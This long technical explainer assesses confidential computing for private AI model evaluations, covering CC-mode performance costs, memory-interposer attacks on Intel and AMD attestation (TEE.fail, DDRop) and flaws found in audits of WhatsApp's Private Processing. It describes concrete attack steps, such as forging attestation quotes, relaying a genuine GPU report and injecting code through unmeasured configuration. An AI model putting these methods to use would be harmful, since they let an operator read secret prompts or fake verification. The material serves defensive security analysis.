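A language model runs on a GPU as a long series of small programs, and the CPU has to tell the GPU to start each one. Asad and Grunseid call this a kernel submission. In CC mode, every submission crosses an encrypted command channel. They timed one at 3.45 microseconds (µs) with CC mode off and 15.7 µs with it on, a difference of about 12 µs. Waiting for the GPU to finish cost nothing extra. The extra time *t* for generating one token should then be roughly

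*t* = *N* × 12 µs

where *N* is the number of submissions per token. If the server works on several prompts at once, the same submissions produce one token for each of them.

To test this, Asad and Grunseid wrote a program that imitates a 36-layer model and makes 181 submissions per step. Turning on CC mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 µs, a rise of 3.7 milliseconds (ms). The formula gives 181 × 12 µs, or about 2.2 ms, which is only 60% of that rise. It leaves 1.5 ms unexplained, although they write that the experiment "establishes the full mechanism".

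Lost overlap between the CPU and the GPU can't account for all of the gap either. The GPU's own work takes about 2.5 ms per step, and 181 submissions at 15.7 µs each take 2.8 ms. Even if the two never overlapped, the step would last 5.3 ms, 1 ms less than measured. Perhaps submitting a real matrix multiplication takes longer than the simple submission they timed. They measured about 31 µs per submission on a machine with all eight GPUs in CC mode, and they advise treating 12 µs as a minimum.

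The explanation may be incomplete, but using a CUDA graph removed nearly all the extra time. A CUDA graph is a recording of many submissions that the CPU can replay with a single command. With the whole step recorded, it took 2,500 µs with CC mode off and 2,589 µs with it on.

Real server programs record only parts of the step. With vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and eight prompts at once, CC mode lengthened each step from 4.51 to 6.79 ms. Asad and Grunseid estimate about 185 submissions per step, and here 12 µs each accounts for nearly all of the increase. The added time per step is fixed, so the relative slowdown is smaller when each step serves more prompts. They project that it would fall from 50% to about 15% at the batch sizes common in production. An evaluator usually has all the prompts ready in advance and can run many together.

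The 34 to 39% loss for Qwen3-8B has a different cause. SGLang, another open-source server program, normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In CC mode, the program has to wait for that copy to finish. With 64 prompts at once, GPU utilisation fell from 74 to 57%, and throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second. Nemotron's design prevents this overlap even on an ordinary machine, so it lost little throughput this way.

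A patch moves the copy to a separate worker thread. On one GPU, it cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, the same as without CC mode. The patch was not yet standard in June 2026, so the two parties may have to add it themselves. They should do this before they agree on the CVM image, because changing the server program later changes the measurements.

### Loading a terabyte of weights

The weights cross PCIe once, when the model loads, and then stay in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted copies at about 10 GB/s per GPU. One CPU core does all the encryption for each GPU, and using more threads doesn't help; with 16, copies to the GPU slowed to 5.4 GB/s. Elsewhere in the paper they report 3.5 GB/s, against 51.6 GB/s with CC mode off, and they don't explain why the 3.5 and 10 GB/s figures differ.

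Suppose a model has 1 TB (1,000 GB) of weights divided evenly among eight B200s, so each GPU receives 125 GB and has 58 GB left for prompts and other data. Suppose also that the weights are already decrypted in the CVM's private memory, and that the eight copies to the GPUs run at once at full speed, each with its own CPU core. This last assumption is the least certain because the paper doesn't report a test of eight simultaneous copies.

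| Copy speed per GPU | Time to load |
| --- | --- |
| 51.6 GB/s, CC mode off | 2.4 seconds |
| 10 GB/s, CC mode on | 12.5 seconds |
| 3.5 GB/s, CC mode on | 36 seconds |

If the program filled the GPUs one after another, the encrypted copies would take between 100 seconds and about five minutes. Any of these times is acceptable for a test that lasts hours. Other steps may well take longer. A disk that delivers 5 GB/s needs 200 seconds to read the file, and the CVM also has to decrypt the weights and hash them to compare the result with the owner's commitment.

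The copy speed becomes a serious problem if the weights don't all fit in GPU memory and the program keeps fetching some of them from CPU memory. Asad and Grunseid advise against running a model this way in CC mode.

### What NVLink encryption costs

Splitting a model over several GPUs adds overhead that patches can't remove. The most common method is tensor parallelism, in which every GPU holds a slice of each layer and the GPUs exchange and add up their partial results as they work through the layers. Blackwell encrypts all of this traffic.

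Asad and Grunseid found that encryption slowed direct copies between GPUs by 11 to 18%, depending on which part of the GPU did the copying. A small write took 14.5 µs with encryption and 3.7 µs without. They report a 10% loss of speed for the operation that adds up partial results, but the speeds they list, 156 GB/s with encryption and 185 GB/s without, give a loss of 16%.

A model first processes the whole prompt and then generates the answer one token at a time. During prompt processing, the GPUs exchange results for thousands of tokens at once, and NVLink's speed limits how fast they can work. During generation they exchange far less, and reading the weights from memory takes most of the time. The first phase takes up a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long, which is why short answers showed the largest losses.

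Using fewer GPUs reduces the traffic. MiniMax-M2.7 fits on four B200s, where CC mode added about half as much overhead as on eight. The four GPUs still delivered 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

Another option is to place different parts of the model on different GPUs instead of slicing each layer. Asad and Grunseid compared the two layouts with 256-token answers. With some tensor parallelism, the loss grew from 9.0% for prompts of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% for prompts of about 32,000. With none, it shrank from 11.1% to 1.9%. The first test used MiniMax on four GPUs and the second used Qwen3.5-397B on eight, although they write that only the layout differed. The size of the layout's effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction is plausible. With the recommended settings, the loss was too small to measure when MiniMax wrote 2,048-token answers to the longest prompts.

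### Testing without profilers and timers

Evaluators lose the use of performance counters and event timers in CC mode, where CUDA's event timer can return negative durations. This matters if they want to measure how much computation a model uses or find out why a test is running slowly, but not if they only score answers. They can still measure time with an ordinary clock or a timer register on the GPU.

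Server programs rely on the same event timer. At startup, they may time several versions of a GPU program and keep the fastest, but in CC mode these measurements are meaningless unless somebody has patched the server program. Different versions can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and may occasionally change a token. Asad and Grunseid compared speeds, not answers, so their benchmark can't show whether scores shift. Before comparing a score from a confidential machine with one from an ordinary machine, an evaluator could run a public model on both to see whether its scores differ.

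According to NVIDIA's release notes, GPUs in the developer variant of CC mode fail attestation. The notes also list as a known issue that the GPU starts in the READY state without anyone setting it. Engineers can still use the developer variant to tune the server program with public weights and invented prompts, then reset the GPU into production mode. NVIDIA does not support its profilers on Hopper machines in Protected PCIe mode.

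Earlier programs can also distort speed measurements by leaving the GPU in a bad state. This made one of Asad and Grunseid's early runs show a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%. They recommend rebooting between runs. In an evaluation, each reboot requires attesting the machine and loading the weights again.

### Models that need more than one server

Eight B200s have about 1.46 TB of usable memory. There are no comparable measurements for larger models, because Asad and Grunseid did not benchmark transfers between servers. CC mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which lets the network card read GPU memory directly on ordinary machines. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its CVM, across the network to a second CVM, and from there to the other GPU, with a staging buffer at each end.

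This route is far slower than NVLink. VentureBeat lists an NVLink bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s per GPU for NVIDIA's Blackwell GB300 racks, about 180 times the 10 GB/s of an encrypted PCIe copy. Tensor parallelism across servers would probably be impractical over this route.

Pipeline parallelism should fare much better. Each server holds a consecutive block of layers and passes on only the output of its last layer. If that output is 16,000 two-byte numbers per token and the servers handle 32 prompts at once, each generation step sends about 1 MB. At the 7.2 GB/s that Asad and Grunseid measured for copies of this size, the data takes 0.14 ms to leave one GPU and another 0.14 ms to enter the next, plus the network delay. Processing the prompts would involve much larger transfers. This is an estimate and would need to be tested on real servers.

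Using several servers also makes verification harder. Each server needs its own CPU quote and GPU reports, and the CVMs have to check each other before they exchange anything derived from the prompts.

NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 could run many of these models without using the network. NVIDIA describes it as a single protected domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, connected by NVLink. Even if each GPU had only as much usable memory as a B200, the rack would hold 13 TB. NVIDIA promises "near-native performance" in CC mode but gives no figures on its product page, and no outside benchmark seems to exist yet. The CPUs are also NVIDIA's, so an evaluator would presumably depend on NVIDIA for both CPU and GPU evidence. Today, Intel or AMD supplies the CPU evidence.

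The same product page describes Confidential Bare Metal, in which model owners run their software directly on dedicated servers in somebody else's data centre, without virtual machines. NVIDIA writes that the owners "operate and verify the environment themselves". This setup protects the weights from the data centre's staff, but it doesn't protect an evaluator's prompts from the model owner, who controls the whole machine.

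## Physical attacks and the dispute over who can rely on the hardware

Whoever houses a server has physical access to it. The evaluator's checks depend on a signing key that the CPU must keep secret, and in October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts this key from Intel servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that the attacker needs physical access, control of the operating system, and an interposer between the CPU and a memory module. They built their interposer setup from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price at about $170,000.

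The researchers attacked machines with the status UpToDate, Intel's highest trust level. With one extracted key, they could use any computer to sign TDX quotes containing any measurements they liked. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives the time needed as about 15 minutes.

Chuang and colleagues then turned to NVIDIA GPUs, attacking two applications built on dstack, a toolkit for running containers in TDX machines. One hosts Jupyter notebooks and the other is a front end for a language model. The researchers presented a GPU report from a different computer, so both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection.

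### Why a genuine GPU report doesn't help

The researchers used a version of the earlier two-server trick without breaking NVIDIA's keys, presenting an accurate report from a real GPU in another machine. A sound CPU quote can rule this out, but they had forged theirs.

Suppose the evaluator uses the earlier policy for one H100, and the model's owner has extracted the key from one of its own Intel servers. The evaluator's broker sends its nonce. The owner gets a fresh report from any H100 in CC mode and puts the hash of that report into a forged quote, along with the agreed measurements, the promised hash of the weights and its own public key. All twelve checks pass, and the broker encrypts the prompt key so that only the owner can read it. The owner can then read the prompts and answer them with any model.

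The evaluator wouldn't be safe even if the GPU report came from the right GPU, because the owner's software, posing as the CVM, would hold the session keys.

On an AMD Zen 5 server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a CVM, despite a new AMD feature that hides the CVM's ciphertext from the hypervisor. They don't report extracting the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's attestation key is exposed because it is held in main memory. An attacker may therefore be able to deceive an evaluator with a key from any genuine Intel server, but to use this attack on AMD, they must reach the server that runs the test while the secrets are in its memory.

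Protecting the attestation key wouldn't prevent every attack on Intel machines either. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose servers share one master key inside their enclaves, and obtained that key through a single server without forging a quote. An operator could presumably try to extract an evaluator's prompt key the same way.

### Cheaper and newer attacks

TEE.fail is one of four attacks with memory interposers that researchers disclosed within about a year:

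| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WireTap, September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracts a key that signs SGX quotes |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | Extracts protected data |
| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracts Intel's attestation key and secrets from AMD CVMs |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Forges a TDX launch measurement and opens running TDX machines to debugging |

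SGX is Intel's older technology, which protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. According to the Ritual engineer's post, WireTap took less than 45 minutes. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, says the attack requires "limited physical access to a server's motherboard". Both attacks used the older DDR4 memory, so buyers of newer servers could hope to be safe from such attacks until TEE.fail appeared a few weeks later.

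DDRop is the most worrying of the four for an evaluator. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that runs at the memory's full speed and can be installed in minutes. After one visit to install it, the rest of the attack needs only software. The $159 covers parts at a quantity of ten, but not research or assembly.

With DDRop, an operator can launch a CVM that contains a backdoor and overwrite its launch measurement with the agreed one. Intel's firmware then produces a valid report containing the false value. The attack leaves no stolen key to revoke. The quote's runtime registers probably wouldn't prevent it, since the backdoored CVM could presumably fill them in correctly.

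The operator can also attack an honest CVM after it has passed attestation. In TDX's default mode, each attempt has a 50% chance of switching on debugging, which lets the hypervisor read the CVM's memory. The operator then restores the original state. The attestation status never changes, so an evaluator who repeated attestation every hour would probably miss the attack. TDX's stronger mode, which uses cryptography to check memory integrity, should prevent this attack, but De Meulemeester and colleagues write that it doesn't stop an operator from forging the measurement of its own CVM.

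Some attacks don't require opening the server. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor can read a CVM's memory or forge valid attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another, which extracts the seed of the attestation key from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Locks and guards don't stop an operator who already controls the host software. Vendors can usually patch such flaws, and an evaluator can refuse unpatched versions. But new firmware presumably can't replace a stolen seed that is fixed in the chip, so an evaluator would do better not to accept Milan processors.

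### What the chip makers replied

In *TEE.fail* (2025), an announcement published on the day of the disclosure, Intel acknowledges that the research extends to 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, the processor family in the B200 server that Asad and Grunseid benchmarked. Intel adds that the work "does not change" its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

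TEE.fail exposes memory that belongs to the CPU, so NVIDIA can't fix the weakness in its own firmware. For the same reason, NVIDIA's stated goal of stopping interposers from leaking main memory doesn't help against this attack.

Excluding physical attacks is defensible for the market these chips were built for. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator handles physical security. But many users adopt TEEs precisely because they don't want to trust the operator. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) states that threat models have always excluded physical attacks, which is right about the CPUs but too broad given NVIDIA's stated goals.

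Existing processors will stay vulnerable because their memory encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, and Intel has indicated that a microcode update can't change this. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger protection but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory, while the server version supports a terabyte. Large models need the larger capacity, so model evaluation can't return to the older design.

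Future chips might resist physical attacks better. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next server processor generation and expand TDX, including with post-quantum cryptography. An SGX enclave currently holds the key that signs every TDX quote, so Intel will need to replace the enclave. If the replacement keeps the key inside the processor, an interposer on the memory bus shouldn't be able to extract it. DDRop would need a separate fix because it doesn't steal the key.

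All of these reports also rely on public-key signatures, and an attacker who could forge those signatures by breaking the cryptography wouldn't need an interposer. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of December 2026 on weaknesses in widely used cryptography names no algorithm, so it doesn't show that attestation signatures are broken. It is still a good reason to ask chip makers when they will move to the post-quantum standards, which the statement describes as unaffected.

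### Whether cheating requires collusion

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEEs as separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data. The case for relying on the hardware depends on different parties filling these roles.

Trask and colleagues argue that, in model evaluation, the operator and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat an enclave, so an evaluator who thinks this unlikely can have very high confidence in the result. They add that even an operator who physically inspected the memory couldn't recover the plaintext. TEE.fail shows that this is wrong. An operator with an interposer needs no help from Intel, and it obtains the kind of secret whose loss, as Trask and colleagues write, breaks the root of trust. Their argument still works in the much narrower case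 of an operator who can't physically access the hardware and has no firmware flaw to exploit.

Their argument about the closed firmware at the bottom of the stack is better. The firmware is identical for every user, so an operator can't vary it to target one evaluator, and a chip maker that shipped a backdoor would endanger all its customers. But a forged identity can target a single victim. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that anyone who can certify a hardware key can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements without having the chip. Her post came out of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

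The other defence of the hardware is that guarded buildings make up for its weakness to physical attack. The Ritual engineer takes this argument seriously, noting that Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, and that an interposer attack there would involve a chain of people who knew about it, any of whom might talk. The post quotes a former Google engineer, Dionna Glaze, who thinks that confidential computing is meant to make compelled disclosure of customer data "technically too expensive", and that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's business.

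This argument is persuasive about thieves and rogue employees, but less so about governments. De Meulemeester and colleagues list compelled access, insiders and tampering during delivery as ways an interposer could get into a server. The Ritual engineer worries more about secret legal demands, and notes that US authorities issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each of which can forbid the recipient to tell the customer. The engineer speculates that such a letter could also force Intel or AMD to hand over individual chips' keys. That seems doubtful, because the letters are demands for records, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they keep copies of those keys. But governments have other powers, and an evaluator that tests models for a foreign government should assume that somebody might use them.

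Neither defence covers an audit in which the model's owner runs the server. In that case, the guards work for the party being audited. Gloria Z raises this problem for international agreements, where "the auditees have physical access to the chips", and regards extracting keys with an interposer as relatively easy for such an adversary. The same problem arises when a company hosts a test of its own model.

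So the answer depends on who has the machine. The remedies are proof of location, a list of accepted chips, tamper-evident seals and inspection by people, and their value differs a good deal between operators:

| Remedy | Neutral cloud | Model owner's data centre | Two rival states |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Location proof | Excludes machines in the owner's hands | Confirms only that the audited party has the machine | Worth little if one side controls the signer |
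| Chip allow-list | Works if the cloud vouches for its chips | Works if the evaluator compiles it and the chips have fresh keys | Identifies a chip but not whether its maker is honest |
| Seals | Hard to arrange | Useful between inspections | One layer among several |
| Inspection | Mostly the cloud's own job | Essential | Essential, with continuous guarding |

### A neutral cloud

Even when an independent cloud company runs the server, the model's owner can extract a key from a server of its own and answer the evaluator in the cloud's place, without breaking into the data centre. An ordinary TDX quote from Google Cloud doesn't rule this out, because Google doesn't sign anything that ties the chip to Google's data centres. The Ritual engineer writes that Google's published firmware, started on a machine in a "basement lab", produces a quote that looks the same as one from Google Cloud.

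Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found a related problem in attested TLS, which ties an encrypted connection to an attested machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection from the legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the evidence to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

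Sakurai's TEE Anchor adds a check of the server's location. The organisation that manages the server signs a certificate for the CPU's unique identifier, and the verifier compares the certified identifier with the one in the CPU's evidence. This works even against a stolen attestation key, because Intel's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from, so an owner who extracted a key from a server in its own building would present the wrong identifier. This would be a thirteenth check in the one-H100 policy.

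The overhead is negligible; Sakurai measured about 5 milliseconds of extra verification time on Intel machines. The organisation can also revoke its certificate for a compromised server without waiting for the chip maker. Sakurai works for Acompany, a Japanese firm with a confidential-computing laboratory, but the code is public and the idea is simple enough to judge on its merits.

Cloud providers and chip makers have other versions of the same idea. AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies them. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let any owner of an Intel server vouch for it with a signature, and Sakurai writes that Intel ships them with its attestation software. Microsoft's Azure signs evidence that a machine is in its cloud, and Google does the same for Confidential Space, its managed container service.

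Proof of Cloud, the alliance that wants to tie a CVM to a separate security chip in the server, currently relies on human witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular hardware. The Ritual engineer doubts that this can scale to every CPU, but it might be practical for a few servers set aside for model evaluations.

The Ritual engineer found that every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards.

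The remaining risk comes from the cloud company, its employees and its government. Sakurai treats attackers with access to the organisation's own machines as out of scope. A cloud company may have little to gain from a stranger's test prompts, but its neutrality depends on whose model is being tested. Google Cloud is a neutral host for another developer's model but not for Gemini, which Google develops.

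### The model owner's own data centre

If the evaluator is worried that the owner will attack the hardware, a location proof only confirms that the server is where the owner can reach it. An allow-list signed by the owner is no better, since the owner could have attacked every server on it. The evaluator has to make its own list of servers and have some reason to believe nobody has tampered with them.

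Inspecting an Intel server just before the test isn't enough, because the owner could have extracted the key months earlier and removed the interposer, leaving the chip looking untouched. Sakurai and the Ritual engineer both mention a factory reset of the chip's attestation identity as a remedy. The engineer says the reset gives the machine a new identifier, so quotes forged under the old one no longer match a current list. The evaluator's inspector could watch the reset, record the new identifier and then seal the server.

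A plausible procedure would go like this:

1. The inspector opens the server and checks that nothing sits between the memory modules and their sockets, and that the modules are the expected ones.
2. The owner's staff reset the CPU's attestation identity while the inspector watches.
3. The inspector records the identifiers of the CPUs and GPUs, closes the case and seals it.
4. The evaluator runs the test and accepts reports only from those chips.
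5. The inspector comes back, checks the seals and opens the server again.

If the evaluator finds the seal broken at the end, the prompts may already have leaked, but the evaluator knows not to trust the score or reuse those prompts. A camera or a guard would give an earlier warning. The first step is the hardest to do well, because De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that an attacker can plant modified memory modules during delivery. An evaluator could avoid that by buying the modules itself from an ordinary shop.

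Nobody seems to have tried this procedure for a model evaluation. It would cost far more than a software check and require the owner's cooperation, though a company that wants credit for an independent score has some reason to agree. Being caught with an interposer would be very embarrassing, but that risk deters a company only if someone inspects the hardware.

Moving the server to the evaluator's building reverses the problem, because the evaluator could then use an interposer to try to steal the weights, which are worth much more than the prompts. For a valuable model, hosting the server in a third party's building is probably the only arrangement that both sides would accept without inspectors.

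### Two rival states

Suppose China and the United States agree to test each other's models. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, so Chinese evaluators would have to consider that the US government could pressure a chip maker into certifying a false key. Chinese developers would have to consider that the chips could contain a backdoor that leaks their weights. Seals and allow-lists don't address either risk, because a chip on the list may itself be untrustworthy. Gloria Z thinks it "likely unacceptable" to rely only on vendors from one country.

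She is still hopeful about TEEs. She calls their security problems "numerous and fixable" and considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest obstacle. Her long-term answer is open chip designs, and early examples include OpenTitan and Caliptra. Calling the problems fixable is fair for future chips, but not for the processors already in data centres.

A treaty would also have to cover more than one machine. Gloria Z notes that a host can start a second virtual machine next to an attested one without the first detecting it. In her example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs hides 1% of its computing power. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, the hidden part performs 10¹⁷ operations per second and reaches 10²⁴ operations, a limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in under four months. An evaluator who only wants a score from one machine doesn't have this problem.

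In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI's technical governance team, Cankaya instead recommends that researchers largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious change in a chip so well that even an electron microscope is unlikely to find it.

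Cankaya's alternative lets each side use its own computers and makes them check each other:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables hash all traffic in and out of the AI servers. The other state receives only the hashes.
2. Later, that state picks some hashes at random and asks for the data behind them.
3. The data goes into a sealed-off auditing room inside the same data centre, where each side has a computer it trusts.
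4. Both computers repeat the recorded work and check whether it broke the agreed rules.
5. A result leaves the room only if the two computers agree.

Both sides have to trust only simple optical components, such as fibre splitters, which they can inspect under a microscope. People or cameras watch who enters the building, inspectors check equipment at random, and seals supplement these measures.

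The scheme relies on deterrence. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the cost of getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. Random checks can make *p* large without much work. If the other side examines 1% of all workloads and recognises every forbidden one it examines, a state that runs 300 forbidden workloads has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of escaping.

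The proposal is an early draft, and Cankaya invites readers to find mistakes in it. Repeating the work requires special care to make a model produce the same output on different computers. Harmless faults can also look like cheating, so the two states would need a procedure for telling them apart before making any accusation. Cankaya wants the added equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally under 1%.

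More fundamentally, the design would not keep a benchmark private. The evaluator could confirm which model answered, but the other side could read the prompts, because the state that owns the data centre keeps the plaintext of the traffic and both computers in the auditing room receive the same inputs. As the Ritual engineer points out, extra independent computers make a result more trustworthy, because one uncompromised machine can expose a false answer, but each is another place from which a secret can leak. Rival states that used Cankaya's scheme for evaluations would probably have to write new prompts for every test and assume that the other side had read the old ones.

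## What independent audits of deployed systems found

In 2025, security firms reviewed deployed services built from the same kinds of parts and found that an operator could sometimes defeat attestation by simpler means than an interposer, such as editing a configuration file.

The audit most relevant to an evaluator covers WhatsApp's Private Processing, which uses a language model to summarise users' messages. Meta owns WhatsApp but isn't supposed to be able to read the messages, even while its servers process them. The service therefore runs in CVMs protected by AMD SEV-SNP, and its models run on NVIDIA H100s in CC mode. A CVM called the orchestrator receives the messages from the user's phone and passes them to a second CVM, where a model writes the summary. The orchestrator then has a model in a third CVM check it. The phone verifies the orchestrator's attestation report, and the orchestrator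 verifies the other two CVMs.

*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of the service by the security firm Trail of Bits before its launch. The reviewers had the source code and access to running machines, and they assumed the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers. An evaluator faces a similar threat when the model's owner runs the server.

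Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Its April 2026 summary, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, reports that Meta fully fixed 16 and partly fixed four before launch. The summary also states that Meta patched every vulnerability that compromised the privacy model. That overstates the fixes, because the full audit lists two of the eight high-severity issues as only partly resolved.

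### Inputs that the measurement didn't cover

When one of Meta's CVMs started, the host attached a virtual disk with certificates, network settings and other configuration files. One file set environment variables, named values that Linux passes to a program at startup. One of these, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load an extra library into the program. A Meta engineer who could edit the disk could set this variable and disguise a malicious library as one of the data files that the CVM copied from the disk, to run code with full administrator rights. The code could then leak users' messages through the logs.

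The attestation report still verified because the CPU had measured the approved image before the CVM read the disk. Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, with values of at most 50 letters, digits, dots, dashes and underscores. The file is still unmeasured, but it can no longer be used to inject code this way. An evaluator would still have to review every setting that the owner can change, since a network address could pass these checks and be the wrong one.

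The host also supplies ACPI tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs that the CVM's kernel runs while it sets up devices. Hess and colleagues created a table for an invented device and included a program that wrote the value DEADBEEF to an address in the CVM's memory. When they read that address from inside the CVM, they found the value there. An attacker could use the same method to read memory or run malicious code.

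The hypervisor passed these tables to the CVM separately from its initial memory, so they didn't affect the launch measurement. Meta fixed this with a new bootloader that compares the tables with an expected hash, which the launch measurement covers. The comparison fails if the operator changes the tables, and changing the expected hash to match would change the measurement.

In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same service for another security firm, NCC Group. They found that the host could attach a virtual network card, which the CVM would switch on automatically. The card had no IP address, but software in the CVM could still send raw packets through it. In an evaluation, the owner's inference code could use such a card to send out the prompts. Meta added a rule that stops the CVM from creating these network interfaces.

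Meta's CVMs also loaded model weights from pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when the file is opened. An evaluator who can't inspect private weights couldn't tell whether a file contained such code, even if its hash matched. Meta has since moved to vLLM and no longer loads weights this way. Hess and colleagues recommend formats such as safetensors, which can't carry arbitrary code, and an evaluator should insist on one.

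### Old firmware and reused reports

An AMD processor, like an NVIDIA GPU, derives its signing key from a secret in the chip and from its firmware. AMD uses the firmware's version numbers for this. Firmware can derive the keys for its own version and older ones, but not newer ones. AMD issues a certificate for each key, and the certificate lists the versions. The attestation report also has a version field, but the firmware fills it in.

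WhatsApp checked only the version number in the report. Suppose the minimum version is 5, and an engineer has a chip with version 1, which has a flaw that lets the engineer take over the firmware. The compromised firmware writes 5 in the report, adds the approved measurement and signs with the key for version 1. The phone accepts the report because the signature is valid, the certificate is genuine and the version number is high enough.

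Meta fixed this by comparing the version in the report with the version in the certificate. In the example, the report has version 5 and the certificate has version 1, so the phone refuses to connect. An evaluator who uses an AMD server needs the same check. The check doesn't help with Milan processors, which can leak the keys for every firmware version, so Hess and colleagues recommend accepting only processors from the next generation, Genoa, or later.

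WhatsApp's reports also lacked a nonce from the phone. The orchestrator created a key pair at boot, put a hash of the public key in its report, and could reuse that report for any number of connections. An attacker who extracted the private key once could therefore pose as the orchestrator indefinitely.

Hess and colleagues describe how Meta engineers could read users' messages without access to the production servers. The engineers would buy an AMD processor, boot the genuine WhatsApp image on it and extract the private key by attacking the memory. They would then put an ordinary computer on Meta's network, give it the key and the saved report, and read the messages that phones send to it. The report would pass verification because it came from a genuine chip running the approved software.

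Meta now has the orchestrator produce a new report for each connection and include a random number from the phone in that report. An attacker can no longer reuse a saved report, and needs either continued access to a compromised machine or the chip's signing key.

Approved software can also become too old to trust. Cloudflare signs Meta's list of approved images, and phones accepted any image it had ever signed, including images with known flaws. Meta added expiry dates after Bakos Lang and colleagues reported this. But a CVM can't rely on its own clock to check these dates, because the host controls the clock and could set it back. Meta's CVMs therefore take the later of their own time and the time in the phone's request. An evaluator could send the current time with its nonce for the same reason.

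### GPU attestation in the design but not in the code

Hess and colleagues compiled a description of the system from Meta's design documents and conversations with its engineers. According to that description, the CVMs collected attestation reports from the H100s and the orchestrator verified them. When the team examined the code, they found that the CVMs switched on CC mode but never requested any evidence from the GPU, and that the orchestrator did not verify any.

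The approved CVM software didn't check the GPU, so a Meta engineer could connect a device that posed as an H100 in CC mode, logged the data and passed it to a real GPU in normal mode. The CPU's report would still be correct, because the CVM would be running exactly that software. The auditors rated this flaw as high severity.

After the fix, the CVM runs NVIDIA's verifier before it starts the main service. The reference values are built into the image, which should stop the operator from substituting values for an older release. When the auditors reviewed the fix, the verifier didn't yet check whether NVIDIA had revoked a certificate, but Meta planned to add this check. The auditors didn't examine NVIDIA's firmware or drivers, and they recommended another review once GPU attestation was complete.

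Hess and colleagues also found that a failed file check did not stop the main service from starting. The CVM was supposed to verify private files, such as model weights, against signed records before starting the service. When the auditors altered one of the files, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway because the start-up settings ran the check first without making the service depend on the result. Meta corrected the settings, and the auditors confirmed that the service no longer starts when the check fails. An evaluator who relies on a hash of the weights should run the same test.

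### The two partly fixed problems

WhatsApp accepted attestation reports from any genuine AMD processor, including processors outside Meta's data centres. Signing keys from compromised AMD processors are freely available online, and Hess and colleagues write that AMD still issued seven-year certificates for them. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that AMD's revocation lists don't cover individual chips, so a verifier needs its own allow-list.

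Meta now records each server's processor when the processor first joins the system, so it can detect later changes, and publishes a hash of each processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Outsiders can check the log for processors whose keys are known to have leaked, but they still can't tell whether somebody extracted a key before the processor joined.

The other partly fixed problem was that outsiders couldn't rebuild the software image from source, and someone at Meta had compiled its bootloader by hand. This fell short of Meta's promise in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system.

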